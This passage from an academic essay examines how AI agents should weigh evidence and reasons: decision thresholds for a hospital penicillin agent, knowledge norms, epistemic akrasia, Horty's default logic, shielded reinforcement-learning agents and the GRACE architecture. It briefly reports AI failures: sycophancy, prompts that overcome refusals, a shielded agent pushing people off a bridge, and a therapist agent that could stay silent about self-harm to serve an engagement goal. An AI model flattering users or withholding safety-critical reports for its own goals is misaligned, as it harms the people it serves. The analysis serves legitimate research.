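So far the agent has compared only releasing with holding, but often it can also test again before deciding. Of the 875 patients in every 1,000 who test negative once, about 816 will test negative again, including 4 who are allergic. The other 59 will test positive on the second test.

With a loss of 100, the agent's best option after one test is to hold every order, for a total of 0. If it tests everyone again and releases only the 816 orders, it gains 812 and loses 400, for a total of 412, or 0.47 for each of the 875 patients. A second test is therefore worth doing if the test itself subtracts less than 0.47 units per patient.

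With a loss of 20, the agent is already above the threshold, but a second test is still worth up to 0.32 units per patient. Releasing all 875 orders without a second test gives 0.52 units per patient, while testing again first gives 0.84. The second test would keep penicillin from 16 of the 20 allergic patients, but also from 43 patients who could safely have taken it.

With a loss of 1, a second test has no value. A patient with one negative and one positive result still has a 0.73 probability of not being allergic, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the agent would release the order anyway. Evidence is worth gathering only if some possible result would change what the agent does.

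An agent that passes the threshold has therefore shown only that acting is better than doing nothing. To justify acting *now*, it must also have had no further check worth doing despite the drawbacks, including any harm to the patient from the delay.

### Acting only on what you know

The threshold lets an agent act on claims it does not know to be true. In *Knowledge and Action*, Hawthorne and Stanley defend a stricter rule, on which you should treat a claim as a reason for acting only if you know it. They add that knowing the claim is also enough, provided that the best option depends on whether the claim is true.

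Their evidence comes mostly from how people criticise each other. If Hannah follows a hunch about where a restaurant is and gets it wrong, her friend can complain that she shouldn't have gone that way because she didn't know the restaurant was there. A doctor who uses a needle without knowing it is safe seems negligent even if he was very confident or the needle turned out to be safe.

They also imagine a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a $5,000 prize. Someone offers you a cent for your ticket, and you reason that you should accept because the ticket will lose and get you nothing. This reasoning is absurd, even though the probability that the ticket will lose is 0.9999. But the threshold explains the absurdity just as well. Selling gains you a cent if the ticket loses and costs you $4,999.99 if it wins, so the probability of losing would need to be 0.999998 to justify selling.

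A variant supports Hawthorne and Stanley better. Suppose someone offers you five dollars for a lottery ticket with an expected return of two dollars. You should sell, but "I will lose" is still a bad reason for selling. Similarly, a surgeon may be right to perform a risky operation but wrong to do so on the grounds that the patient will not die. In both cases the expected values favour the act, and the mistake is to rely on the premise.

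Hawthorne and Stanley accept this division. They use expected value to choose the act, and their rule governs which claims someone may use as reasons. On their view, whatever you know has a probability of 1 for you, so an agent whose evidence leaves a 2.3% chance of allergy does not know that the patient is not allergic. If the agent knows that this chance is low enough, it may still release the order for that reason.

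The two reasons can lead to different actions later. Someone who thinks rain is likely takes an umbrella on her walk, but she would cancel the walk if she thought it *would* rain. Suppose the agent releases a drug with a loss of 20 and saves "not allergic" to the patient's record as a settled fact. Another program might then rely on the record to release a drug with a loss of 100, even though 0.977 is not enough support for that release.

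### Excused or justified?

One objection to Hawthorne and Stanley's rule comes from justified beliefs that are true only by luck, like that of the man with the stopped clock. Philosophers call these *Gettier cases*, after Edmund Gettier. Suppose the hospital laboratory files another patient's negative report under this patient's name, and her own test was also negative. The agent's belief that her test was negative is true and reasonable, but it isn't knowledge. The agent seems to have done nothing wrong by relying on the report, yet it has broken the rule.

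Defenders of the rule that we should act only on what we know reply that someone who wrongly thinks he knows, but has every reason to think so, has broken the rule but has an excuse. He loses that excuse if he is aware that he doesn't know, as when a doctor realizes he doesn't know whether the needle is safe. *Must We Act Only on What We Know?* suggests that the rule is controversial mainly because it implies that nothing short of knowledge could warrant acting on a claim.

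Low-stakes acts raise a different objection. Schwarz points out that people often don't know which option will turn out best, so the most they can reasonably do is choose one with a good chance of success and little downside. For example, if a driver at a fork in the road thinks the restaurant is more likely to be on the left and can't check, he should turn left. Hawthorne and Stanley answer that he can act on something he does know, such as that three of the five people he asked said "left".

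This answer doesn't help with a woman who rushes out the door with an umbrella because she is 40% confident of rain, but who hasn't had time to learn how likely rain really is. Hawthorne and Stanley say that she too has broken the rule for an understandable reason. They compare her to someone who fights off an axe-murderer before sorting out the inconsistencies in their own beliefs.

The reply is consistent, but it stretches the idea of an excuse. In Austin's sense, to excuse yourself is to admit you did something bad, but it is hard to say what the woman should have done instead. Staying to work out the chance of rain would have been worse. The rule seems more plausible when the act affects someone who could demand better evidence. Hawthorne and Stanley describe a wife who remarries five years after her husband goes missing in a war, reasonably believing he is dead. If he comes home, he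 may not accept that her belief was justified.

It is also unclear whether the rule could apply to an AI agent. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that some scholars deny that AI systems have justified beliefs in the way humans do. If they are right and knowledge requires such beliefs, AI systems know nothing, and the rule would forbid them to treat any claim as a reason. The paper mentions *reliabilist* views as an alternative. On these views, a system's outputs can be justified without any understanding, so long as the system reliably tracks the truth.

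### Whether the stakes affect knowledge

Most people would say they know what day it is, but they would refuse a bet that pays one euro if they are right and ends the world if they are wrong. This is a problem for the view that everything you know has a probability of 1, which seems to imply that you should bet on what you know at any odds. Hawthorne and Stanley suggest, as one possible response, that people lose knowledge when the stakes rise. This is a form of *pragmatic encroachment*, the view that whether you know something depends partly on practical matters, such as how bad a mistake would be, and not only on your evidence and other matters related to truth.

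Fantl and McGrath (2002), in *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification*, introduce the view with two train journeys. In the first, you are going to Providence for a relaxing visit, and a stranger on the platform says that the train makes all the little stops, including Foxboro. You don't much care whether it does, and your evidence seems good enough for you to know that it stops there. In the second, your career depends on reaching Foxboro, and you overhear the same remark. You have the same evidence, but now it seems that you don't know the train stops there and should check.

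Fantl and McGrath don't rest their case on these reactions, because there are other explanations for them. Richard Foley distinguishes what it is rational to believe from what it is responsible to believe given all of your goals, and thinks that only responsible belief depends on the stakes. Keith Lehrer suggests that in the second case you do know, but should be cautious about saying so. *A Remark on the Bank Cases* argues that such examples are ambiguous about which proposition the person is supposed to know. In the train case, the proposition could be that the train is scheduled to stop in Foxboro or that it actually will.

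Instead, Fantl and McGrath argue from a connection between knowing and acting:

1. You know a claim.
2. You know that if the claim is true, a certain action is the best thing you can do.
3. So you know that this action is the best thing you can do.
4. So it is rational for you to do it.

If the action isn't rational, you must lack one of the two pieces of knowledge. In the second train case, you know that boarding without checking is best if the train stops in Foxboro. But boarding without checking isn't rational, so you don't know that it stops there.

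A later paper, *Pragmatic Encroachment* (Fantl and McGrath 2012), extends the argument to the reasons people have for their beliefs. Suppose you are in bed, your career depends on a file, and your computer was due to back it up at one o'clock. If "the file is backed up" is a reason to believe the file will be there in the morning, it is also a reason to believe that getting up to check would be a waste of time. It is then hard to deny that it is a reason to stay in bed. To avoid this conclusion when the stakes are high, we have to say either that a claim must be certain to be a reason for anything, or that the stakes affect which claims are reasons. Fantl and McGrath prefer the second option because hardly anything is certain.

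Unlike Hawthorne and Stanley, they allow you to know a claim whose probability is below 1. But they require that you should in fact prefer whatever you should prefer on the assumption that the claim is true. After one negative test, the hospital's agent fails this condition for a drug with a loss of 100. If the patient is not allergic, releasing the drug is better than holding it, but on the agent's evidence holding is better. With a loss of 20, the agent meets the condition if releasing and holding are the only options.

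If the hospital then buys a second test that costs only 0.1 units, the agent fails the condition again. Assuming the patient is not allergic, another test would be a waste, but in fact it is worth up to 0.32 units. The agent would therefore lose any knowledge it had about this patient, even though the evidence hasn't changed. Defenders of encroachment can accept this, since it is like saying that you don't know the file is safe if you ought to get up and check. But the threshold can change while the probability stays the same, which is a good reason not to store "known" as a permanent label in an agent's records.

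Hawthorne and Stanley think this account also gets the explanation backwards. In their view, boarding the train would be irrational because you don't know where it stops, whereas Fantl and McGrath seem to say that you don't know because boarding would be irrational.

### Given the facts, the beliefs or the evidence

An agent can follow the threshold perfectly and still harm a patient, so we have to say whether it did what it ought to have done. Besides the objective standard of the facts and the subjective standard of the agent's beliefs, there is the standard of its evidence, because an agent may fail to believe what its evidence supports. Holly Smith (2011), in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, discusses three views that the philosopher Michael Zimmerman distinguished:

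- **The Objective View:** you ought to do what is in fact best.
- **The Subjective View:** you ought to do what you believe is best.
- **The Prospective View:** you ought to do what has the greatest expected value on your evidence.

Suppose a patient is allergic, her test comes back negative, and the agent misreads the report as positive. With a loss of 20, the agent ought to hold the order given either the facts or its beliefs, but release it given its evidence. If it holds the order, it protects the patient only because its misreading cancelled out the test's error.

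The best-known test of these views is a case in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (Jackson, 1991), adapted from Donald Regan. In Zimmerman's version, a doctor named Jill is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug B would partially cure him. One of drugs A and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but Jill can't tell which.

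| Option | Possible results on Jill's evidence | Expected value | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 50% complete cure (50), 50% death (−100) | −25 | 50 |
| Drug B | Certain partial cure (40) | 40 | 40 |
| Drug C | 50% complete cure (50), 50% death (−100) | −25 | −100 |
| No drug | Certain permanent illness (0) | 0 | 0 |

Jill should give drug B, even though she can be certain that either A or C is better. Giving A instead of B would gain 10 units if A is the cure and lose 140 if it is the poison. By the threshold formula, she would need to be 93.3% sure that A is the cure to justify giving it, but she is only 50% sure. A test that identified the cure would be worth up to 10 units.

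Zimmerman uses the case to argue against the Objective View. A conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong overall, and a conscientious doctor in Jill's position would give drug B. But on the Objective View, Jill knows that giving B is wrong, so Zimmerman concludes that the view is false.

An objectivist can reply that "ought" has two senses: objectively, Jill ought to give A, but given what she believes, she ought to give B. Zimmerman objects that Jill asked one question and has received two answers. *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness* (Graham 2021) still tentatively defends objectivism about wrongness, and an objectivist could also use Smith's two replies to Zimmerman's argument.

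The first concerns what Jill believes about ethics. Suppose she is 99.98% sure that the Objective View is correct. A conscientious Jill would still give drug B, despite thinking it 99.98% likely to be wrong. The same is true at 99.998%, and at any higher figure short of 100%. It is hard to see why a conscientious person may take any risk of acting wrongly short of certainty, but may never do what she is certain is wrong.

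Smith's second reply is that Zimmerman's argument would also refute the Prospective View. Harry, another doctor, has a patient with a tremor. If he does nothing, she might at worst lose the use of her right foot. If he gives her either of two treatments, she might lose the use of a hand. He doesn't know any of the probabilities, but a reliable colleague tells him that doing nothing does not have the greatest expected value. Smith thinks a conscientious Harry would still do nothing, to avoid the worst outcomes. He would then be deliberately doing what the Prospective View says is wrong.

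One could deny that Harry should do nothing. Zimmerman says that someone who can't tell which option is prospectively best ought to choose that option anyway, and he admits that this answer is unhelpful. But then an objectivist can give Jill the same unhelpful answer about the option that is in fact best. Smith's replies show only that Jill's case doesn't refute the Objective View, not that the view is true. An agent that has to choose a drug without knowing the facts still needs some rule it can apply.

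### When an agent's own check disagrees

Some evidence is about how well an agent reasoned rather than about the question it was trying to answer. Suppose an AI agent reads a program's source code and correctly concludes that attackers can exploit one of its functions. Without finding any particular mistake, a reliable evaluator then warns that investigations like this one are usually flawed. The source code is *first-order evidence* about the function, while the warning is *higher-order evidence* about whether the agent reasoned well. The warning is misleading in this case because the agent's reasoning was correct.

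Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, asks what should happen if the agent's own self-assessment accepts the warning while the agent keeps its conclusion. Someone is *epistemically akratic* if she believes a claim while also believing that her evidence does not justify it. Many designers would say that the agent should give up the conclusion. Philosophers disagree:

- On *defeat* views, the warning removes the justification that the source code provided, so the agent should give up the conclusion.
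- On the *right-reason* view, nobody can be rationally mistaken about what rationality requires, so the agent should reject the misleading warning.
- On *level-splitting* views, the code can justify the conclusion while the warning justifies the negative self-assessment, so the agent may keep both.

Agolli tries to settle the design question without settling this dispute. The argument runs roughly as follows:

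1. The strongest case for always giving way to the self-assessment is that the agent can't distinguish misleading warnings from accurate ones well enough to do better.
2. This can be false of an AI agent. The process that decides which conclusions to keep may use an internal signal of sound reasoning that the self-assessment can't access.
3. If the signal is good enough, keeping some of the conclusions that the self-assessment rejects does better than dropping them all.
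4. So a negative self-assessment warrants scrutiny, but it should force withdrawal only if there is evidence that this improves results among the conclusions the agent would otherwise keep.

Agolli illustrates this with 1,000 invented cases in which the agent has received a warning. In 900 of them the reasoning really was bad. Keeping a well-founded conclusion scores +1, keeping an ill-founded one scores −1, and dropping a conclusion scores 0. Dropping everything therefore scores 0, and keeping everything scores −800. The self-assessment relies on a fallible check of its own, which the process for keeping conclusions does not use:

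| Internal signal | Self-assessment | Well-founded | Ill-founded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Approves | 38 | 1 |
| Present | Rejects | 57 | 44 |
| Absent | Approves | 2 | 19 |
| Absent | Rejects | 3 | 836 |

An agent that keeps a conclusion whenever the signal is present scores 95 − 45 = 50. If a veto then removes every conclusion that the self-assessment rejects, the score falls to 37. The self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases, but the veto changes the outcome only in the 101 cases in the second row, and the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of them. A checker that is reliable overall can therefore be wrong more than half the time when it overrules the agent.

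When an agent's conclusion conflicts with its self-assessment, either one may be mistaken. Agolli also describes an auditing agent that decides a company paid an invoice twice because two entries share an identifier, although identifiers in that ledger are not unique. In its self-assessment, the agent correctly rejects the conclusion, but it keeps the conclusion anyway. A designer who sees only the disagreement can't tell this agent from the one that was right about the software. Training an agent to make its conclusions and self-assessments agree doesn't solve the problem, because the agent might learn to approve whatever conclusions it keeps.

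The second premise is the most vulnerable. Agolli cites Orgad and colleagues (2025), who trained a classifier on a language model's internal states. In one test, the classifier separated the model's correct answers from its errors with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.74 for the model's own assessment (0.5 is chance). But a correct answer can come from bad reasoning, and no study has yet measured a signal of sound reasoning. No one has shown, either, that such a signal guides what a model keeps after a credible warning while remaining unavailable to its self-assessment. Agolli accepts both points and claims only that such an agent is possible.

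A defeat theorist can also accept the arithmetic but deny that the agent's belief is justified, since a habit can produce good scores without giving the agent adequate grounds. Agolli leaves open whether akrasia is ever rational. An agent might also use its conclusion to dismiss the warning, reasoning that the function is exploitable and so the evaluator must be wrong. Agolli answers that somebody must establish the signal's reliability independently, by comparing the conclusions the agent keeps with the facts. But if the self-assessment then takes that track record into account, it will approve the disputed conclusions itself, and the akrasia will disappear. The conflict therefore results from poor communication within the system, which its developers may be able to fix.

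The result also depends on the stakes. Agolli's rule for keeping a conclusion has the same form as L/(L + B), and the example sets the loss equal to the gain, so the threshold is 0.5. The disputed conclusions are well-founded 57 times in 101, or 56% of the time, which is just above the threshold. The veto would do better if the loss from keeping an ill-founded conclusion were more than about 1.3 times the gain from keeping a well-founded one. A claim with a 56% record would also fall far short of the 0.952 that the hospital's agent needs to release a drug when the loss is 20.

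Agolli allows for this by separating what an agent believes from what it does. Suppose that a correct report again scores +1 and an incorrect one −1, and that verifying a conclusion before reporting it lowers the score by 0.2. Verification then raises the expected score of a disputed conclusion from 0.13 to 0.36, but lowers that of a conclusion approved in the self-assessment from 0.95 to 0.77. So the agent should verify the disputed conclusions before reporting them and report the approved ones unverified, even though it has reason to keep both.

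## Weighing reasons for and against an action

The threshold L/(L + B) works only if two numbers can account for every reason for or against releasing a drug. Suppose the patient has an infection that penicillin would cure, and her tests have made an allergy very unlikely, but she has told the staff she doesn't want penicillin. Her refusal is a reason against releasing the order. But it is hard to say how many units of harm the agent would do by ignoring it, and many people would say her refusal shouldn't be measured that way.

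The philosopher W. D. Ross thought that we have several basic duties that don't reduce to one another, such as keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, helping other people and not injuring them. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he called them *prima facie duties*. You ought to fulfil such a duty unless it conflicts with another that matters more in the circumstances, and Ross offered no formula for deciding which matters more. The Latin phrase usually means "at first sight", which is misleading because Ross thought these duties still count when others outweigh them, as the broken promise does in the earlier case of the drowning child.

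If the agent holds the antibiotic order because the patient refused, her infection is outweighed as a reason for that order, but it is still a reason to offer her a different antibiotic. An agent that deleted every outweighed reason would not consider offering one.

### Requiring, justifying and excluding

Even a separate weight for each reason may be too crude. Suppose the hospital asks a healthy woman to join a risky drug trial that will help future patients. She may volunteer or decline, although it would be foolish to run the same risk for nothing. Yet if we only compare weights, it seems that she must volunteer when the benefit to others outweighs the risk to her, and must decline when the risk outweighs the benefit. If the two balanced exactly, she could do either, but then she would have to join a slightly more useful trial.

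Joshua Gert gives each reason two kinds of strength. *Requiring strength* is the power to make it wrong not to act, and *justifying strength* is the power to make an act permissible that would otherwise be wrong. Gert developed the distinction mainly for rational rather than moral action. On one formulation, an option is permissible if the reasons for it have at least as much justifying strength as the reasons for the alternative have requiring strength.

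Suppose the benefit to future patients has a justifying strength of 8 and a requiring strength of 1, while the risk to the volunteer has a strength of 5 for both. She may volunteer because the benefit's justifying strength (8) is at least the risk's requiring strength (5), and she may decline because the risk's justifying strength (5) is at least the benefit's requiring strength (1). Both choices would still be permissible if the trial were somewhat more useful and the benefit had strengths of 9 and 1.

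In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), Joseph Raz described reasons that are not weighed against other reasons. A friend offers Ann an investment late one evening, and she has to decide that night. She declines because she is too tired to trust her judgement. Her tiredness is a reason not to act on her own assessment of the investment, which may be excellent. Raz called this an *exclusionary reason*, meaning a reason not to act for certain other reasons.

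A patient's refusal may be exclusionary too, and one can test this by supposing that she needs the treatment more. If the refusal only outweighs the benefit of treatment, a severe enough infection would justify giving her the drug against her will. If it excludes her own medical benefit from the agent's reasons, no amount of that benefit would justify doing so. Even then, the agent could still count other reasons, such as the danger that an infectious patient poses to others on the ward.

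### Horty's default logic

John Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2012) gives exact rules for reasoning with conflicting reasons. The version below is the one that Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, built into the design of a learning agent. A *default theory* is a triple ⟨W, D, <⟩:

- W is a set of facts and other background information.
- D is a set of *default rules* of the form X → Y, which says that X is a reason for Y.
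- < is a priority order. If r < s, then rule s has priority over rule r. The order can leave some pairs of rules unranked.

A *scenario* S is any subset of D, meaning a set of rules that the agent might act on. Relative to a scenario, Horty defines four properties of a rule:

- It is *triggered* if its premise follows from W and the conclusions of the rules in S.
- It is *conflicted* if the negation of its conclusion follows from W and the conclusions of the rules in S.
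- It is *defeated* if some triggered rule has priority over it and, given W, has a conclusion that contradicts its own.
- It is *binding* if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

A scenario is *proper* if it contains exactly the rules that are binding in it. An ideal reasoner acts on a proper scenario.

In the hospital case, W contains two facts: the patient has an infection, and she refuses penicillin. D contains two rules:

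- i: infection → release the order
- f: refusal → do not release the order

The refusal has priority, so i < f. The two rules give four candidate scenarios. In all four, both rules are triggered because both premises are in W, and f defeats i because it has priority.

| Scenario | Conflicted rules | Binding rules, with the priority | Binding rules, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | None | f | i and f |
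| {i} | f | None | i |
| {f} | i | f | f |
| {i, f} | i and f | None | None |

With the priority, {f} is the only scenario that contains exactly the rules that are binding in it, so it is the only proper scenario and the agent ought to hold the order. The empty scenario fails because it leaves out f, which is binding. The scenario {i} fails because f defeats i. The scenario {i, f} fails because its conclusions contradict each other, and a contradiction entails everything, including the negation of each conclusion.

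Without the priority, nothing defeats i, and both {i} and {f} are proper. Horty discusses two ways to read obligations off such a theory. On the *conflict account*, the agent ought to do whatever follows in at least one proper scenario, so it ought to release the order and also ought not to. On the *disjunctive account*, it ought to do only what follows in all of them, which here is just to release the order or hold it. (Baum and colleagues print these two definitions the other way round, but their agent follows the disjunctive account as described here.)

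The logic partly captures Ross's idea. The infection rule stays triggered even when it is defeated, so the infection still counts as a reason. But the rule's only conclusion is to release penicillin, so nothing more follows from it once it is defeated. If the hospital instead writes the rule as "infection → treat the infection", and other antibiotics are available, the two rules no longer conflict. {i, f} is then the only proper scenario, and the agent ought to treat the patient without penicillin. How much an outweighed reason still affects what the agent ought to do therefore depends on how the rule is worded.

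In Horty's fuller version, rules can also have conclusions about other rules. One rule can raise another's priority or exclude it from consideration, so the account can represent Raz's exclusionary reasons. Suppose the patient was delirious when she refused. If that excludes f, then {i} is the only proper scenario and the agent ought to release the order, even though refusals have priority over infections.

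### Agents that learn reasons from correction

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Baum and colleagues put Horty's logic between such an agent and its actions. Their example is a small grid world in which the agent must carry a package across a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent pulls them out. The agent will also push someone in if it steps onto their square of the bridge. At each step, the system works as follows:

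1. It reads off the morally relevant facts, such as "someone is on the bridge" or "someone is drowning". The designers supply these labels.
2. It checks which obligations can be met together. Each obligation corresponds to a set of action sequences that would fulfil it. If no single next action begins a suitable sequence for both of two obligations, the system adds to W that they exclude each other.
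3. It computes the proper scenarios and picks one at random if there are several.
4. It removes every action that doesn't fit the obligations in that scenario. This filter is called a *shield*.
5. The agent chooses among the remaining actions in the usual way, by expected reward.

The system starts with no rules, and therefore no restrictions. It learns rules from a *moral judge*, a person or program that reports violations in the form "you should have done Y because of X". The system adds the rule X → Y if it's missing, then ranks that rule above every rule in the scenario the system acted on.

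Suppose the system already has the rules "someone on the bridge → wait" and "someone drowning → rescue", but no priority between them. When both conditions hold, the system chooses between the rules at random, and here it chooses waiting. The shield removes the move towards the bridge, so the agent stays where it is. The judge reports that the agent should have carried out a rescue because someone was drowning, and from then on the system gives rescuing priority over waiting.

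People can easily give feedback this way, since it is how they normally criticise each other. It is also risky, because one correction settles the priority for every later case with the same labels. The feedback must also be consistent. If a second judge later said that the agent should have waited, and the system recorded both priorities, each rule would defeat the other. Neither would be binding when they conflict, so the shield would permit any action in the cases the judges cared about. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work.

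They also distinguish two ways an agent's action can be justified. It is *internally* justified if the reasons the agent has favour it overall, and *externally* justified if the reasons that actually exist favour it overall. Correction is meant to make the two agree, but whether it does depends entirely on the judge.

### What the experiments found

Dargasz (2025) built and tested such an agent in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. One neural network handled deliveries, a second took over when the agent had to rescue someone, and a third estimated which moves would push a person off the bridge. The judge was a program with fixed rules that ranked rescuing people above not pushing them. After 100 episodes of feedback, the agent had learned both rules and their intended priority.

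Dargasz then compared it with an agent trained by a method from Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which has no rules and combines the rewards for delivering, rescuing and not pushing into a single score. Each ran for 1,000 episodes:

| | Reason-based agent | Single-score agent |
|---|---|---|
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
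| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The reason-based agent did what its judge had taught it. It detected a conflict between its obligations in 44 episodes, the same as the number of pushes, and it rescued someone in every episode where anyone was in the water. It made fewer rescues because it often delivered the package before anybody fell in.

However, the single-score agent behaved better. When someone blocked the bridge, it waited a step for them to move and still reached the drowning person in time. So the 44 conflicts were probably avoidable. They arose because the system had to hurry to the rescue, and it could not do so in its next step and also leave the bridge clear. If the duty to rescue had allowed any route that arrived in time, waiting a step would have satisfied both duties.

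Neither the reason-based agent nor its judge could observe how long a person would stay afloat, and Dargasz argues that putting the rescue first was sound reasoning under that ignorance. The rival couldn't observe this either, but it had learned in training that a short wait did little harm. The reason-based agent's priority order could not include such information.

Some of the rival's success may not carry over to other settings, because it had also learned where the person would fall in and waited there. That would be useless on a map where people fall in elsewhere. Its good behaviour also depends on the weight designers give to the moral rewards. Dargasz calculated that the smallest sufficient weight was 0.53 if the agent always started from the same position, but 3.56 if it could start anywhere. The higher figure came from a case where the agent is about to deliver its package and has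 to turn back for a rescue.

Two further results show that having the right reasons doesn't guarantee good behavior. Dargasz trained one agent without a shield on a map with two bridges, one blocked by a motionless person. It learned to take the blocked bridge. When Dargasz switched the shield on, the agent kept trying to enter that bridge and delivered no packages in 1,000 episodes. An agent trained with the shield on used the other bridge and delivered all 1,000. In another test, the judge kept correcting an agent whose rules were already right. The judge required the agent to stay off an occupied bridge and to rescue whoever had fallen in first, but the agent's networks had learned only to avoid actual pushes and to save the nearest person. Adding or re-ranking rules can't fix this kind of fault.

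Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, extend the design to almost any AI agent, including language models. In GRACE, a Moral Module uses Horty's logic to decide which types of action are permissible, and the original agent chooses an action from among them. A Guard then checks the choice and can block it, while a Moral Advisor supplies corrections. They describe how it would work for an invented AI therapist:

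1. The therapist starts with the rules "private data → protect it" and "the patient expresses a wish → follow it", and wishes have priority.
2. A patient writes that he is going to the park to hurt himself. His location is private, so the therapist does nothing. The advisor objects, and the system adds the rule "foreseeable harm → report it" with priority over privacy.
3. The patient sends the message again and adds that nobody should intervene. The duty to report now conflicts with his wish, and no priority settles the conflict. The Moral Module permits either course and the underlying agent chooses.

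Under Horty's definitions, a rule can defeat another once it is triggered, even if the agent isn't acting on it. In the last step, the duty to report therefore defeats the privacy rule even if the therapist follows the patient's wish and reports nothing. Oddly, nothing in the theory would then stop the therapist from passing the patient's location to an advertiser. The privacy rule stays defeated, whereas an argument in the argumentation frameworks described earlier can recover once its attacker fails.

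Jahn and colleagues report no experiments with GRACE itself, though they mention two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. They plan to measure how much the restrictions reduce performance, how reliably they hold, and whether the system can learn from real human advisers.

### Can an optimiser respond to norms?

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, published in February, argues that no amount of training could make a system of the usual kind respond to norms. The main target is language models trained by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare outputs, a reward model learns to score outputs accordingly, and further training raises the language model's score. The core of the argument is this:

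1. A system that norms govern must treat some boundaries as closed to trade. It must also be able to stop when it detects a threat to one of them, rather than because stopping scores higher.
2. A system whose every step maximises a single score can do neither, because enough of one value always makes up for the loss of another.
3. Language models trained in this way are such systems.
4. So norms cannot govern them.

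In Sarma's example, accuracy adds 100 to the score, and the system gives up accuracy whenever doing so yields at least 101 units of user satisfaction.

The first premise conflicts with Ross's view that any duty can give way to a weightier one. A person who broke a promise to save a child would have traded a boundary away, yet she would be responding to norms as well as anyone can. Sarma could say that only some boundaries must be absolute, or that a boundary may yield to a better reason but not to a bigger reward. The second answer is plausible, but it makes systems that rank reasons harder to rule out, since they also let boundaries yield to better reasons.

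The second premise is mathematically false. Suppose an agent compares options first by whether they respect the patient's refusal, and considers the medical benefit only if they are equal on that. This is a *lexical* priority, named after the way dictionaries order words. The agent would hold the order rather than release it against her will, even if releasing it had a benefit of a million units. A single score can have the same effect if the other rewards are limited. If no benefit can exceed 1,000, a penalty of 1,001 for overriding a refusal always outweighs the benefit. Similarly, Sarma's system would never give up accuracy if user satisfaction could not exceed 10.

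Sarma objects that a lexical agent must at some point stop improving its primary objective and turn to the secondary one, which reveals the level at which the primary objective becomes tradeable. This doesn't apply to the strict comparison above, where the agent never gives up any of its primary objective, but the objection is much stronger when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose there is always a small chance that the records have missed a refusal. An agent that put minimising this chance before everything else would never release any drug, because holding the order is always slightly safer. To be useful, the agent must ignore risks below some level, such as 1 in 1,000, and whoever sets that level decides how much risk of overriding a patient to accept in return for the benefits.

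The third premise is doubtful too. A language model in use repeatedly draws the next word from a probability distribution that training has shaped, without comparing outputs by reward. Sarma makes a similar point in defence of human beings: evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive success, but it produced mechanisms that don't calculate reproductive success at each moment. One could say the same of training and the network it produces. Whether a trained network contains anything that works like Sarma's alarm is then an open empirical question. Sarma points to *sycophancy*, in which models agree with users' false statements, and to prompts that overcome models' refusals. These failures show that many trained boundaries are weak. But people also flatter and give way under pressure, and Sarma treats that as a failure to use a capacity they still have.

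The reason-based agents are a harder case for the argument. The shield removes an action before the agent compares any rewards, and no reward for delivering the package can bring the action back. The shield acts because certain facts hold, and it interrupts the choice, which is close to what Sarma requires of an alarm. Sarma considers GRACE and replies that controlling an optimiser from outside doesn't turn it into an agent. That may be true of the optimiser, but the hospital deploys the whole system and is concerned with whether the releases are justified. Elsewhere, Sarma accepts that an added component that doesn't optimise might provide what is missing, and treats this as a design question to be answered case by case.

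Two parts of the argument do apply to GRACE. First, Sarma distinguishes norms from rules, and holds that no finite list of rules can anticipate every situation that a norm covers. A reason theory is a finite list of rules, and a fact that nobody has supplied a label for triggers none of them. Second, when the rules leave a conflict unresolved, as with the suicidal patient, GRACE returns the choice to the optimiser, which can then trade the patient's safety against his wishes or against whatever else it pursues.

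### When reasons do not settle the matter

When an agent has no priority between two reasons, the reasons may be equally strong or incomparable, or nobody may have taught the agent yet which is stronger. Horty's logic treats these situations alike, but the agent should not make the same choice in all of them.

Suppose a patient can have an operation that will probably give her a longer life, or treatment at home that will give her more good months with her family. Neither option seems better. They don't seem equally good either, since a slightly shorter hospital stay would then make the operation the better choice, and she might still be undecided. Philosophers use this *small-improvement test* to argue that some options are *incomparable*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. (Ruth Chang thinks that many such options are comparable after all, but in a fourth way,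 which she calls being "on a par".)

If two reasons are equally strong, picking between them at random is fine. Dargasz defends this with the story of Buridan's ass, which starved because it could not choose between two equally good piles of hay.

If the options are incomparable, each choice is permissible on its own, but a series of choices can still go wrong. Suppose the patient is booked for the operation with the shorter stay. The agent switches her to home treatment. The next day it reconsiders and switches her back to the operation, but by then only the longer stay is available. Neither switch was to a worse option, but she now has a plainly worse option than the one she started with. A justified agent would record its first choice and keep to it unless something relevant changed.

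An agent should also be careful about how it chooses when the reasons are deadlocked. In GRACE's example, the therapist may consider how likely the patient is to harm himself and whether an intervention would succeed, and these are good grounds for a decision. But it may also choose whatever best serves its own goal. It reports the danger because this fits the goal of good therapy. If its goal were to keep patients using the app, the same design could lead it to stay silent. In the operation example, it is better to ask the patient, because the reasons concern her own life and her preference can settle a choice that the reasons leave open.

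If a priority exists but the agent hasn't learned it, choosing at random is hard to justify whenever the agent could ask first. The agent in the bridge world learns that rescues come first only after it has waited when it should have gone to help. That mistake does no harm in a simulation. In the hospital, asking a doctor about an unranked conflict, like ordering a second skin test, is worthwhile if the answer could change the decision and the delay does little harm.

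### What these agents still lack

In an August 2026 paper, Knoks and Slavkovik assess three other attempts to build moral agents with reinforcement learning. Several of their criticisms also apply to GRACE and to the agents that Dargasz tested, though the paper discusses neither.

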